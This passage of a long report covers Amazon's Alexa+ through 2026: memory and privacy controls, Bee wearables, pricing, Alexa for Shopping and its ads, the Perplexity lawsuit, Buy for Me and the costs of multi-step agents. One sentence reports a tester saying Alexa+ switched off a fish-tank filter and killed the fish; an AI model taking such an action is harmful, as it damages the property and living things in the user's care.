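Eleven months after CES, Amazon's list of Alexa+ features included most of what Panay's restaurant story required. Amazon said customers could ask Alexa+ to remember a restaurant they wanted to try, a frequent flyer number or a family recipe. They could tell it that they were vegetarian and their partner gluten-free, and expect its recommendations to reflect this. It could also answer questions about documents they shared and learn rules for their calendar, such as leaving 30 minutes free before a yoga class.

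The original Alexa already had a feature called Remember This, which Digital Trends reported was live for customers in the United States. It worked much like a notepad. Alexa+'s main advance is that it can use a stored fact for a different request, for instance by leaving meat out of a recipe because of something a customer said about their diet.

In July, *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* (Bonnett, 2026) reported that Alexa+ could remember personal details and preferences from conversations days or even weeks earlier. The article is a guide to features and gives no test results, so the best independent evidence is still the reviews from 2025, which found the assistant's memory unreliable. Amazon may have improved it since then, but the article doesn't show by how much.

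In May 2026 Amazon added a page called About You, where customers can view, edit or remove the personal details that shape their shopping recommendations. They can also ask Alexa for Shopping, the version of the assistant in Amazon's shop, "What do you know about me?" In Amazon's example, someone mentions to an Echo Show that their sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, and Alexa for Shopping can later suggest suitable flour. This is an example of the "context between these devices" that Panay had talked about at CES. That context is valuable to Amazon because it can use a casual remark in the kitchen to recommend a product.

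### Bee joins Alexa+

Amazon launched the link with Bee on 15 October 2026, when it introduced two new recording devices. The Frontier is a band for the wrist or clothing and costs $74.99. The Eclipse attaches magnetically to the back of a phone and costs $99.99, though Amazon did not give a release date, according to Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*. Both have a button that turns the microphone on and off.

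Owners can connect Bee to Alexa+ and ask an Echo for a summary of a meeting, their to-do list or something they discussed earlier. They can also connect Bee to Amazon's shop. Dotson (2026) reported in *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* that products and preferences from their conversations could then appear on Amazon's home page and in Bee's apps.

If Panay had been wearing a Bee with the microphone on, it could have recorded his children's restaurant suggestions without anyone having to address Alexa. But it would also have recorded the jokes, the restaurants they ruled out and everything else they said at dinner, so its software would have had far more to sort through.

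The connection also costs extra. Every Bee owner gets 14 days of memories and summaries free, but Rao listed the Alexa+ and Amazon connections among the benefits of Bee Pro, which costs $11.99 a month. Few Alexa customers are likely to buy a second device and pay monthly for it, at least at first. For most people, Alexa's memory in December 2026 consisted of what they had told or sent to Alexa, plus their Amazon account records.

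### Memory in ChatGPT and Gemini

Panay presented memory as an advantage over rivals, but Eadicicco pointed out that ChatGPT and Gemini could also remember context from earlier conversations. OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in 2024, at first as a list of saved facts. In April 2025 it began to let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, including details the user had not asked it to save. Google introduced similar recall in Gemini in 2025, and that August it began turning on by default a setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats.

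Google also took an approach similar to Amazon's idea of drawing context from other services. In January 2026, the week after CES, it began letting some paying customers in the United States connect Gemini to their Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. For questions about work or travel, a person's email is probably more useful than their Echo requests. A Gmail account might already contain a restaurant confirmation, a flight booking and a message from a friend who is coming to dinner, so the user wouldn't have to tell the assistant about them.

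Alexa's memory does differ in one important way, because a whole family may talk to one Echo, while people mostly use ChatGPT and Gemini through personal accounts. A personal chatbot can remember what Panay wanted for dinner, but it would learn about his daughter's suggestions only if he passed them on, whereas Alexa can hear them from her directly. Amazon can also easily use what Alexa remembers, because Alexa can already change the lights, put a recipe on the kitchen screen or add peanut-free noodles to a grocery order.

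By the time of CES, Amazon's rivals already offered saved facts, recall of past chats and some use of other services, so Amazon was mostly catching up on memory. Rivals would find shared household memory the hardest part to match, and it also raises the most difficult privacy problems.

### What customers can see and delete

CNN asked Panay how Amazon would respond to privacy concerns and to the criticism that Alexa+ was another way to fill people's Amazon shopping carts. He replied that Amazon gives customers a choice and that they can change how long it saves their recordings and transcripts. NBC Palm Springs (2026), summarising CNN's report, added that Amazon described personalisation as optional.

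Customers can control Alexa's memory, but they have to use different controls for different kinds of memory. Some information also remains after they delete its source.

| What Alexa or Bee keeps | What customers can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings, transcripts and typed requests | Review and delete them in the privacy settings, or have Amazon delete them automatically | Notes, learned preferences, and records of actions and product searches |
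| Shared files | View, download or delete each file | Extracted text, summaries, descriptions of images, and calendar events made from the file |
| Remember This notes | Review them, and archive one or all | The help page describes archiving but not deletion |
| Shopping preferences | View, edit or remove them on the About You page | Separate records such as past orders |
| Bee transcripts and summaries | Delete them at any time | Anything the customer has already shared with another service |

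Amazon says it keeps some information even after a customer deletes a chat so that it can continue to remember their preferences. Someone who told Alexa about a pregnancy and then deleted the chat could still get recommendations based on the pregnancy. Similarly, if a customer uploads a medical letter and later deletes it, Amazon may keep the text it extracted or a summary. Deletion also takes time, and Alexa can use the data in its answers until the process has finished.

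Some of this makes practical sense, since few people would want to lose a dentist's appointment because they had deleted the request that created it. That reason is weaker for a private fact that Alexa picked up without being asked to remember it. About You is the closest thing to a list of such facts that Amazon describes, but it is for details that affect shopping.

Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+* explains how to archive notes by swiping them in the phone app. Archiving usually means hiding something without deleting it, and Amazon does not explain whether Alexa+ can still use an archived note. With Alexa+, customers can no longer delete their voice history by speaking, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, and have to use the app or the privacy website. Owners of the original Alexa could turn on deletion by voice and then say, "Delete everything I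 said today."

ChatGPT has a similar problem, because deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it. But users can switch off saved memories and the use of past chats. ChatGPT and Gemini both have a temporary mode for conversations that should leave no memory. A mode like this would be especially useful on a speaker in a shared kitchen.

Customers who want to share less with Alexa can also avoid linking their email or calendar. But Amazon has withdrawn the setting for processing speech on the device, so they cannot normally keep the audio of their requests off its servers. They have to trust Amazon to delete recordings properly, which was the issue in the 2023 government case.

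Amazon may also give the developers of outside skills relevant information from a customer's conversations with Alexa+. In Amazon's example, someone who has discussed snorkelling gear and beaches asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa passes on those details so that the playlist suits the trip. This may well produce a better playlist, but few people expect a music company to receive details of their conversations about snorkelling gear.

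### One person's notes on everyone's speaker

A kitchen Echo, unlike most phones, has several users and no lock, and Amazon warns that anyone using a supported device logged in to the account can access Remember This notes. If a woman tells Alexa to remember the ring size for a surprise proposal or the date of a medical appointment, her partner, a child or a babysitter could later hear it by asking, "What did I ask you to remember last week?" They could do this without meaning to snoop, because that is one of the questions Amazon suggests for retrieving notes, and Alexa might answer a visitor with the owner's notes.

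Voice ID helps with some kinds of personal information, but Amazon does not say it restricts access to notes, and recognition can fail. Profiles also have to belong to the same Alexa account. According to Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?*, someone whose profile is on a different Amazon account does not get an individual experience on another person's device, even if both accounts are in one Amazon Family. Couples with separate accounts may not realise this.

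Alexa can also reveal something it remembers without being asked. A recipe suggestion could reveal one household member's new diet to the others, and a shopping recommendation could give away a present. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* describes keeping context for the profile a customer is logged in to. This should limit the problem if everyone uses their own profile, but it may not help much on a shared device where nobody switches profiles.

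The simplest protection would be for Alexa to treat some facts as private by default and either read them out only to a voice it recognises or send them to the owner's phone. This would be less convenient, because Alexa would sometimes refuse the right person when they had a cold. Alexa would also have to leave family facts, such as a child's shoe size, open to both parents. Amazon chose the more convenient arrangement for notes, so customers have to decide what is safe to tell Alexa.

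Bee can record people who do not own the device and may not have consented. Amazon says that Bee never stores audio, that a green light shows when it is recording, and that only the customer can read the transcripts unless the customer shares them. The newer models use what Amazon calls Bee Private Compute, a secure environment that is supposed to keep the data from everyone, including Amazon. These measures mainly protect the owner. A colleague whose remarks end up in a transcript cannot review or delete them, and may not know what the light means. Dotson reported that privacy advocates therefore distinguish the purchaser's control from that of bystanders.

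An earlier Bee privacy notice was also less reassuring than the marketing. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* found that the company could collect voice patterns, health data and location, and that as of September 2025 it had shared limited data with outside advertisers. That notice predates the new devices, whose terms may differ. Amazon faced similar criticism over its Halo wristband, launched in 2020 and since discontinued, which analysed the emotional tone of the wearer's voice. Senator Amy Klobuchar was among those who raised concerns.

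Panay told CNN that people sometimes change their minds about privacy, and that "the narrative changes quickly" if customers get something they love and need. He is probably right about many buyers. Millions of people put microphones in their kitchens for music and timers, and according to Amazon hardly anyone used the setting that kept recordings off its servers. But buyers can accept this tradeoff only for themselves. The babysitter, the visiting friend and the colleague across the table get little of the benefit, and Alexa's usefulness to its owner gives them no reason to change their minds.

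## Alexa+ opens to all US customers and absorbs Amazon's shopping assistant, February to June 2026

Amazon ended Early Access in the United States on 4 February 2026, a month after opening Alexa.com to all its testers. US customers no longer needed an Echo or an invitation to use the website, only an ordinary Amazon account.

### Free, $19.99 a month or part of Prime

Prime members got unlimited use of Alexa+ for their whole household on Alexa devices, the website and the phone app. People without Prime could buy the same service for $19.99 a month, or use a free text chat on Alexa.com and in the app. Amazon recommended the free chat for quick answers, planning and research. The free chat did not work on Echo speakers, so people without Prime had to pay to use Alexa+ on them.

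Amazon did not disclose how much free use it allows, so free users can't tell how many questions they have left. Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Generally Available in the US* reported that at launch Amazon wrote only that access would be "limited based on use". Amazon kept that wording when it revised its description of the tiers in September.

Alexa+ costs more on its own than as part of Prime. The separate subscription is $19.99 a month. Prime, which includes Alexa+ as well as free delivery, films and music, costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year, according to PPC Land, a news site about marketing. Over a year, Alexa+ alone comes to $239.88, about $101 more than an annual Prime membership. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy it separately. The $19.99 price probably serves mainly to put a value on something that Prime members get free.

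PPC Land saw Alexa+ as a way to make Prime more attractive rather than as a direct source of income. A family that runs its lamps, calendar and shopping lists through Alexa+ has one more reason to keep its membership. Amazon also hopes that members will buy more, and reported that testers had made three times as many purchases by voice, though people had bought little through the original Alexa. Members pay the same however much they use Alexa+, but every request adds to Amazon's computing costs.

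### Existing owners get Alexa+ without asking for it

Amazon began moving Prime members to Alexa+ before the general release. Its notice to them described the upgrade as quick and automatic, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*. Members could not refuse in advance. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reported that many noticed the change only when Alexa sounded or behaved differently, and that the lack of choice bothered people on Reddit more than any fault in the assistant.

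Some owners also had practical complaints, including slow replies and trouble with simple requests such as playing Christmas songs. Others said skills had stopped working and routines needed fixing, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. Some found that Alexa+ could not read their Kindle books aloud, which is a much more serious problem than slow replies for people who can't read print. People also disliked the new voice, whose cadence one TechRadar writer called "Valley Girl".

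The same writer collected favourable comments in TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology*. One owner asked Alexa+ how much flour and how many eggs a pancake recipe needed and which ingredients were left, and it followed the conversation throughout. These accounts come from people who chose to post about Alexa+, so they can't show how common either experience was. But the complaints about speed and old commands match what reviewers found in 2025.

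Amazon mainly responded that people could return to the original Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Saying "Alexa, enter Alexa+" switches them back. One owner reported being "flooded by ads" after leaving Alexa+ and returned to it to escape them, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026). Another claimed that switching the language to Canadian English stopped the ads. The original Alexa already carried ads on Echo displays, so neither report shows that Amazon treated returning customers differently.

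Amazon kept the original Alexa available after the general release. When customers' Alexa+ benefits end, their device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode switched on, according to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*. This mode lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. Customers who want their Echo to behave as it did before Alexa+ may have to turn Follow-Up Mode off.

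### An agreement with OpenAI that does not name Alexa

The day after the general release, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon was in talks to use OpenAI's models in some of its products, including Alexa, with OpenAI employees helping to customise them. The Information had reported the talks first. The arrangement would have been unusual because Amazon was promoting Alexa.com as an alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

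Amazon and OpenAI announced an agreement on 27 February. Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. Most of the rest of the agreement concerned cloud computing. For products like Alexa, the important part was a promise to develop customised models that Amazon's developers could use in "customer-facing applications", alongside Amazon's own Nova family. The agreement did not commit Amazon's teams to putting an OpenAI model into any particular product.

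GeekWire found no mention of Alexa in the documents that Amazon filed with the US financial regulator. Amazon's commitment to invest $35 billion, the larger part of the investment, ends if its agreement with OpenAI to collaborate on models ends. OpenAI can trigger the payment by going public or by reaching a milestone that Amazon blacked out in the filing, and the commitment expires at the end of 2028. The collaboration agreement is secret, so outsiders can't tell which models Amazon will get or on what terms.

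There is no public sign that Alexa+ has used an OpenAI model. Amazon still named only Nova and Anthropic as the sources of Alexa+'s language models in the release announcement it revised in September 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also mentions only Nova and Claude in its description of the router, though as examples, not a full list. Amazon could add another model without customers noticing.

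### Rufus becomes Alexa for Shopping

On 13 May 2026 Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping in place of Rufus, a chatbot that had answered questions in its shop since February 2024. Amazon said the new assistant combined Rufus's information about products with Alexa+'s information about the customer, but elsewhere it wrote that it had "renamed" Rufus. Rufus had used Claude, Nova and a model that Amazon trained on its catalogue, customer reviews and other text.

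Shoppers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant's answers appear by default when someone types a suitable question into Amazon's main search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). The assistant works in the shopping app, on Amazon's website and on Echo Show displays, and customers need neither Prime nor an Echo to use it. Amazon also put its entire shop on the Echo Show, so people can now look at products while they ask about them, which removes one of the main disadvantages of shopping through a speaker.

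Alexa.com remains the place for general questions. If someone asks Alexa for Shopping to switch on a lamp or play music, it sends them to Alexa+ on the website or in the Alexa app.

Amazon's store and customers' home devices share information with each other. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks an Echo Show about detergent for a Bosch dishwasher. When the dishwasher later breaks down, the customer types only that it is flashing the error code E07. Alexa for Shopping already has the make on record and suggests how to fix a drying fault. It can also use past orders and details about family members, pets, interests and diets. All this relies on Amazon keeping people's shopping and conversation history, as Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* pointed out.

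Amazon had a strong commercial reason to make the assistant more prominent. It credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion a year in additional sales and said that shoppers who used it were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, according to PPC Land (2026). The second figure does not show that Rufus persuaded them, because people who ask detailed questions about a vacuum cleaner are probably already closer to buying one than people who are just browsing.

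### From a laptop question to an order

Another of Amazon's examples is a parent looking for a laptop for a student. The parent might type "Which laptop is good for a student who edits video?" into the search bar. Software first has to classify this as a question or an ordinary search. Research on Rufus, which PPC Land summarised in April, found that ten-word queries brought up an AI answer about 68% of the time and single words only 15%. Typing just "laptop" would therefore usually have produced the familiar list of search results.

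The assistant then looks for products to suggest. Justin Leigh, the head of Workflow Labs, pieced together from public sources how Rufus did this, and the renamed version probably works similarly. A model interprets the shopper's request, software looks up suitable products, reviews and customers' questions, and a language model writes an answer from them. The search relies heavily on fields that sellers fill in, such as a product's intended use, and Leigh found that most brands leave about half of these fields empty. The answer could therefore omit a laptop that is excellent for video because its maker left the relevant fields blank.

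The answer names about five products, while a page of search results would show about 50. The parent can have Alexa compare some of them side by side. They pick one that costs $700, and can check its price history over the past 30, 90 or 365 days to see whether that is a good price. If it fell to $600 in July and again in November, it may be worth waiting for the next sale. If it has never cost less than $680, it might never reach a target price of $600.

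The parent sets a price alert at $600. When the price falls that low, an Echo at home announces it, and the parent tells Alexa to buy the laptop. The parent should check the delivery address before ordering, because the default is probably the family home and the student may be at college.

They could also have authorised Alexa to buy the laptop without asking again. Amazon offers several arrangements, and they differ in who makes the final decision:

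| Arrangement | What starts it | What Alexa does | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alert | The price reaches a target | Notifies the customer | Customer |
| Scheduled Action | A date or a condition | Notifies the customer or adds items to the cart | Customer, at the checkout |
| Auto-buy | The price reaches a target | Orders with the default payment method | Made in advance |
| Buy for Me | The customer taps a button | Orders from another company's website | Customer, before Alexa contacts the shop |

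Scheduled Actions can combine conditions. In Amazon's example, Alexa adds a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer has not bought it in the past two months. Auto-buy is riskier, because Alexa may place the order at night or long after the customer has bought the same thing elsewhere. When Amazon introduced auto-buy for Rufus in November 2025, it gave customers 24 hours to cancel.

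It is unclear how many people want an assistant to buy things for them. OpenAI let people pay inside ChatGPT but ended the feature in 2026, and several retailers said customers had bought little that way, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. Amazon at least starts with customers who already have a card and an address on file.

### Whether Amazon's assistant favours Amazon

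A shop that owns the assistant can profit from the assistant's advice by promoting its own brands, selling places in the answers to advertisers, or leaving out cheaper offers from other shops. With only five products in an answer, a small bias could matter more than it would on a page of 50.

Some evidence suggests that Amazon has favoured its own brands in ordinary search. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to record what volunteers saw when they searched. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features, with an advantage 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. Amazon said the data were inaccurate and denied favouring its brands in search, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon preferences its products over competitors’ in search, new research finds*. The US Federal Trade Commission made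 a similar accusation when it sued the company in September 2023.

This kind of bias is difficult to prove because Amazon's products may deserve a higher position for qualities that researchers cannot observe, such as durability (Waldfogel, 2024). Shoppers also may not lose much from it. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) describes an experiment in which shoppers who could not see Amazon's brands chose similar products instead and did not search any harder.

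The little evidence about the assistant itself suggests that it didn't favour Amazon's own brands. Amalytix, a firm that analyses Amazon data, examined more than 1,300 products that Rufus recommended in 2024 and found that only about eight (0.6%) were from Amazon Basics, Amazon's best-known brand. PPC Land concluded that the suspicion of favouritism lacked support, but a proper test would also need to compare that share with how often Amazon Basics appeared in ordinary results for the same searches. Amazon can also benefit when the assistant recommends other brands. About 94% of the recommended products used its paid storage and delivery service, so it would have earned a fee on nearly all of them. Popular products often use that service anyway, so this doesn't prove bias.

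Advertising is a more obvious conflict because Amazon sells it openly, taking in $68.6 billion from it in 2025. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes a parent asking Alexa for the best lamp for a child's room as an engaging moment for advertising. Companies that already advertise in Amazon's search results are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping, and Amazon also enrols them in ads on Alexa+.

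Some of these ads take the form of a question. Intentwise's *Explained*, a guide for advertisers, describes how a shopper looking at televisions might see the suggestion "Which Samsung TVs are good for gaming?" with a small grey "sponsored" label. Clicking it opens the assistant's answer, followed by a product with an add-to-cart button. Amazon began charging for these prompts in March 2026. *Advertising in the Age of Rufus*, by Acadia, another firm that works with advertisers, notes that labels do not always clearly distinguish paid suggestions from unpaid ones. People may also take a written answer as advice, even if they would recognise a banner as an ad.

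On 23 June, Amazon introduced ads on the Echo Show that let people order a Papa Johns pizza or buy concert tickets without leaving the conversation. In Amazon's example, someone sees the pizza ad on a Friday night, and Alexa, which has their favourite topping on record, offers to order a large pepperoni. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) presents this as a convenience. It is convenient for someone who wanted that pizza, but the ad also uses the assistant's memory to help sell what an advertiser has paid to promote.

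Buying ads does not seem to get a product into the assistant's ordinary recommendations, at least not directly. In May and June, Autopilotbrand.com, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, asked Alexa for Shopping 1,963 questions such as "what is the best queen mattress?" It compared the 12,810 recommendations with Amazon's search results for the same products. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reported that 64% of the recommendations were outside the top ten unpaid results, and 41% did not appear on the visible results page.

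Only 14.3% of the recommended products had a sponsored listing on the search page, and most of those also appeared in its unpaid results, so about 2.4% of all recommendations were products that the page showed only as ads. The company that made the comparison used a single US account, and it has an interest in persuading brands that high rankings and ads are no longer enough. The comparison also leaves out ads inside the chat and doesn't assess whether the mattresses were any good. Still, the overlap should have been much larger if Amazon had simply copied its paid listings into the answers.

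Daniel Rausch said that Alexa for Shopping would show ads only when they were relevant and improved the experience, and that Amazon wanted to show people more products. The results from Autopilotbrand.com partly support him, since the assistant looked far beyond the first page. But each customer still gets a short list. Relevance is also a weak safeguard, because an ad for a $90 lamp is relevant to someone who wants a lamp even if a better one costs $40.

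Other chatbots are not neutral advisers either, and OpenAI and Google also sell advertising. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,528 real requests for buying advice. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference for one in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. These changes make ChatGPT's confident advice look somewhat arbitrary, but they do not show that advertisers influenced it.

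The clearest limit on Amazon's assistant is its coverage of other shops. In January, Alexa.com offered Techlicious's tester only radiators from Amazon. Alexa for Shopping can now show products from elsewhere through Shop Direct, but Amazon describes these as "not currently sold on Amazon". If Amazon sells a radiator for $120 and another shop sells the same one for $95, Shop Direct would apparently leave out the cheaper offer. The feature fills gaps in Amazon's range without exposing its prices to direct competition, so shoppers still need another tool to compare prices between shops.

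### Outside agents on Amazon, and Amazon's agents elsewhere

An independent agent could make that comparison, but Amazon has tried to keep such agents off its site. It had blocked 47 AI bots by April 2026, according to Leigh's research. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the agent. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (text that identifies a program to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

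Amazon said that Comet broke its terms of service, worsened the shopping experience and put customers' privacy at risk. According to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also argued that visits by AI agents forced it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers. That filtering is a real cost, but Amazon also has ad revenue to lose, because an agent that goes straight to the right product doesn't need sponsored listings.

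A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. The case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers under two anti-hacking laws. Comet takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for the next step. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the judges held that the customer had accessed Amazon with the agent's help. They also gave little weight to Amazon's warning that the agent might fail to pick the best product or price. The decision was preliminary and left Amazon free to sue on other grounds, such as breach of its terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

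Meanwhile, Amazon was using its own agent to buy from other companies' online shops. When a customer taps the Buy for Me button in Amazon's app, Amazon orders the product from the seller's website with the customer's payment and delivery details. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon, noticed orders from strange addresses ending in buyforme.amazon. She discovered that Amazon had copied her product listings. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reported that customers then began to complain. The Decoder reported that the founder of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing brand, found 4,000 of her products on Amazon.

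Amazon told GeekWire that participation was optional and that it promptly removed any business that asked by email. It also said it checks that products are in stock and prices are correct, but some sellers reported listings for products they had sold out of. In March 2026, Amazon began accepting product data directly from merchants that wanted to participate.

The two cases differ. Comet worked inside password-protected accounts, while Buy for Me uses public shop pages. Amazon's orders came from recognisable addresses and shops could opt out, whereas Perplexity carried on after Amazon had refused. But Amazon expected outside agents to get its permission first, and it did not ask for Burzio's. A small shop could opt out only after discovering the programme, and by then it might already have had to deal with customers who had received the wrong item.

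## Costs, new countries and rivals, July to December 2026

By the summer of 2026, every customer in the United States could use Alexa+, and Amazon was looking for ways to run it more cheaply. In early July, Business Insider published details from internal planning documents about Moonraker, an unreleased project that would make Alexa a better agent but would be expensive.

### Moonraker

Moonraker would let Alexa complete several linked actions from one request, such as "book me a ride and text my friend", according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*. One of Amazon's own examples for Alexa+ was already booking lunch and then texting a friend, and Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge had controlled her lights, thermostat and vacuum cleaner with a single sentence in 2025. Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex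 tasks* (2026) therefore overstates the difference when it presents this as something Alexa+ could not do. Tate (2026), in *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant*, is probably closer when he writes that Moonraker would handle such tasks "more effectively".

Tuohy's three commands were independent, so the vacuum cleaner could have started even if the thermostat had failed. But a text about a ride has to wait for the booking, so the model needs to use the result of each step to plan the next. This may be why Amazon's engineers tested Moonraker with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which they used for advanced reasoning and for answers with visual content.

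In a planning document from earlier in the year, employees called Moonraker the "highest cost" new initiative in Alexa+. They expected that in 2026 alone it would need more than $100 million worth of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. They also raised the possibility of delaying or shrinking the project. The Next Web reported that some of Amazon's leaders thought the Alexa team had already spent too much on AI models.

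Amazon could easily afford Moonraker. Its operating income was $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026), so $100 million is about a third of one per cent of that quarter's profit. But the Alexa division had lost billions of dollars before, and Prime members would pay nothing extra for the new abilities. Amazon also can't rent GPUs to cloud customers while Alexa is using them, and its cloud sales grew by 39.3% in the same quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years.

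The documents also mention that Amazon had lined up "hundreds" of Nvidia GPUs, which seems too few to account for the projected bill. Assuming each GPU costs $5 an hour, 500 of them would cost about $22 million a year. The $100 million therefore probably included a wider release later in 2026, or other computing that the news reports do not describe.

Amazon declined to comment and does not appear to have announced Moonraker by early December. It may have delayed the project, cut it back or added parts of it to Alexa+ without using the name. The planning document was already months old in July, so Amazon may have changed its plans before the public heard of the project.

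Mistakes were also a reason for caution, along with cost. One early tester of Alexa+ said that it had turned off the filter in their fish tank and killed the fish. An assistant that carries out longer tasks has more chances to make such a mistake, and the customer may not find out until the last step.

### What a six-step task costs

A chatbot usually calls the model once to answer a question, but an agent calls it again after every step, and each time the model has to process the instructions, the original request and the results so far.

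The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions and other text, and writes 100 tokens to answer a question. For a longer task, it writes 100 tokens at each of six steps, and each completed step adds 1,000 tokens of commands and results to what it must read next. The amount it reads therefore grows from 3,000 tokens at the first step to 8,000 at the sixth, for a total of 33,000. Reading costs $3 per million tokens and writing costs $15.

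| | One answer | Six steps | Six steps with reused processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read at full price | 3,000 | 33,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens read at a tenth of the price | 0 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Tokens written | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Cost | about 1 cent | about 11 cents | about 4 cents |

The task has six times as many steps but costs about ten times as much. The last column shows how much Amazon could save through caching, which means storing the results for text the model has already processed. Amazon's engineers were already caching fixed instructions.

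A customer who asked for ten of these tasks a day would cost Amazon about $32 a month without caching, more than twice the monthly price of Prime. Few people would ask for that many, but a flat membership fee gives members no reason to limit their use, and Amazon has to plan for their combined use. A million such tasks a day would cost about $39 million a year.

A cheaper model does not always reduce costs. According to The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena AI, a company that compares models, listed several things that determine the cost of a task, including the price of reading and writing, how much processing the software can reuse, how many extra operations the task needs, and how reliably the model completes it. If the model in the example succeeds 90% of the time and the software repeats every failed attempt, each completed task costs about 12 cents.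 A model at half the price that succeeds only 40% of the time costs about 13.5 cents per completed task, and the customer waits longer.

That calculation is generous to the cheaper model because it counts only computing, not the harm from a wrong message or ticket.

### Less Claude in everyday requests

Amazon was also trying to cut the cost of requests that Alexa+ already handled. Business Insider obtained other documents, from late 2025 to early 2026, that show Amazon moving requests from Claude to its own models. According to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), Amazon also used more caching and more "deterministic" responses to avoid running the models unnecessarily.

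A deterministic response is always the same for a given input, so ordinary software can often produce it. The original Alexa handled timer requests in roughly this way. Handling common commands this way should make Alexa+ faster and more reliable as well as cheaper.

The move to weaker models is riskier. The News International said the aim was to use expensive models only when necessary, which depends on the router identifying difficult requests before any model has tried to answer them. If it sends too many of these requests to a cheap model, Amazon saves money but customers get worse answers. Neither account gives error rates from before and after the change.

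The documents are also relevant to the dispute over how much of Alexa+ ran on Claude. Almost a year after Amazon said Nova handled over 70% of conversations, Claude still cost enough that Amazon reorganised its systems to use less of it. This is consistent with Amazon's figure, since Claude may have handled the longest conversations.

Amazon also had reason to hurry because Anthropic will charge it by the token from 2027 under a renegotiated contract, as The Next Web reported in June. That would make every extra step in a task more expensive. The Next Web also reported that Alexa for Shopping is among the products that depend on Claude, and that Amazon was considering OpenAI's models as an alternative.

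Some Amazon engineers had begun to distill Claude into smaller models for internal use, according to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can perform nearly as well as the large one on a narrow task and costs much less to run. The article does not connect the work to Alexa, though the technique would suit an assistant that has separate experts for music, shopping and lighting.

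In July, Amazon was winding down most of its Nova family of AI models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, to concentrate on one new frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon has not said exactly which Nova models Alexa+ uses, so it is hard to tell how much this affected the assistant. On 1 December, Amazon introduced a cheaper "open-weight" model, which other companies can download and run themselves, together with a new computing system. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, described it as an offer to businesses. There is no public sign that Alexa+ uses the model.

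### Paying by voice, and an Echo for the bedside

In July Amazon released new tools for smart-home manufacturers and added a way to pay for bookings by voice. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reported that the tools let manufacturers connect more of their products' features to Alexa+. For example, a customer might be able to choose a washing machine's wool cycle by voice instead of only starting and stopping the machine. Manufacturers have to add these connections first, so customers with older or less popular products may notice no difference.

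With the payment feature, Amazon Wallet, users don't need a checkout page like the one Tuohy reached when she tried to buy concert tickets. Paying by voice is more useful on an Echo without a screen, or for someone whose hands are covered in flour.

Voice checkout also removes a chance to check the order, because a checkout page shows the customer the date, the number of tickets and the total together. Tuohy missed a wrong date that Alexa+ read out to her. She could easily change that restaurant booking, but many tickets are harder to change. A fast voice checkout also makes the PIN she wanted more important in a home with children or visitors.

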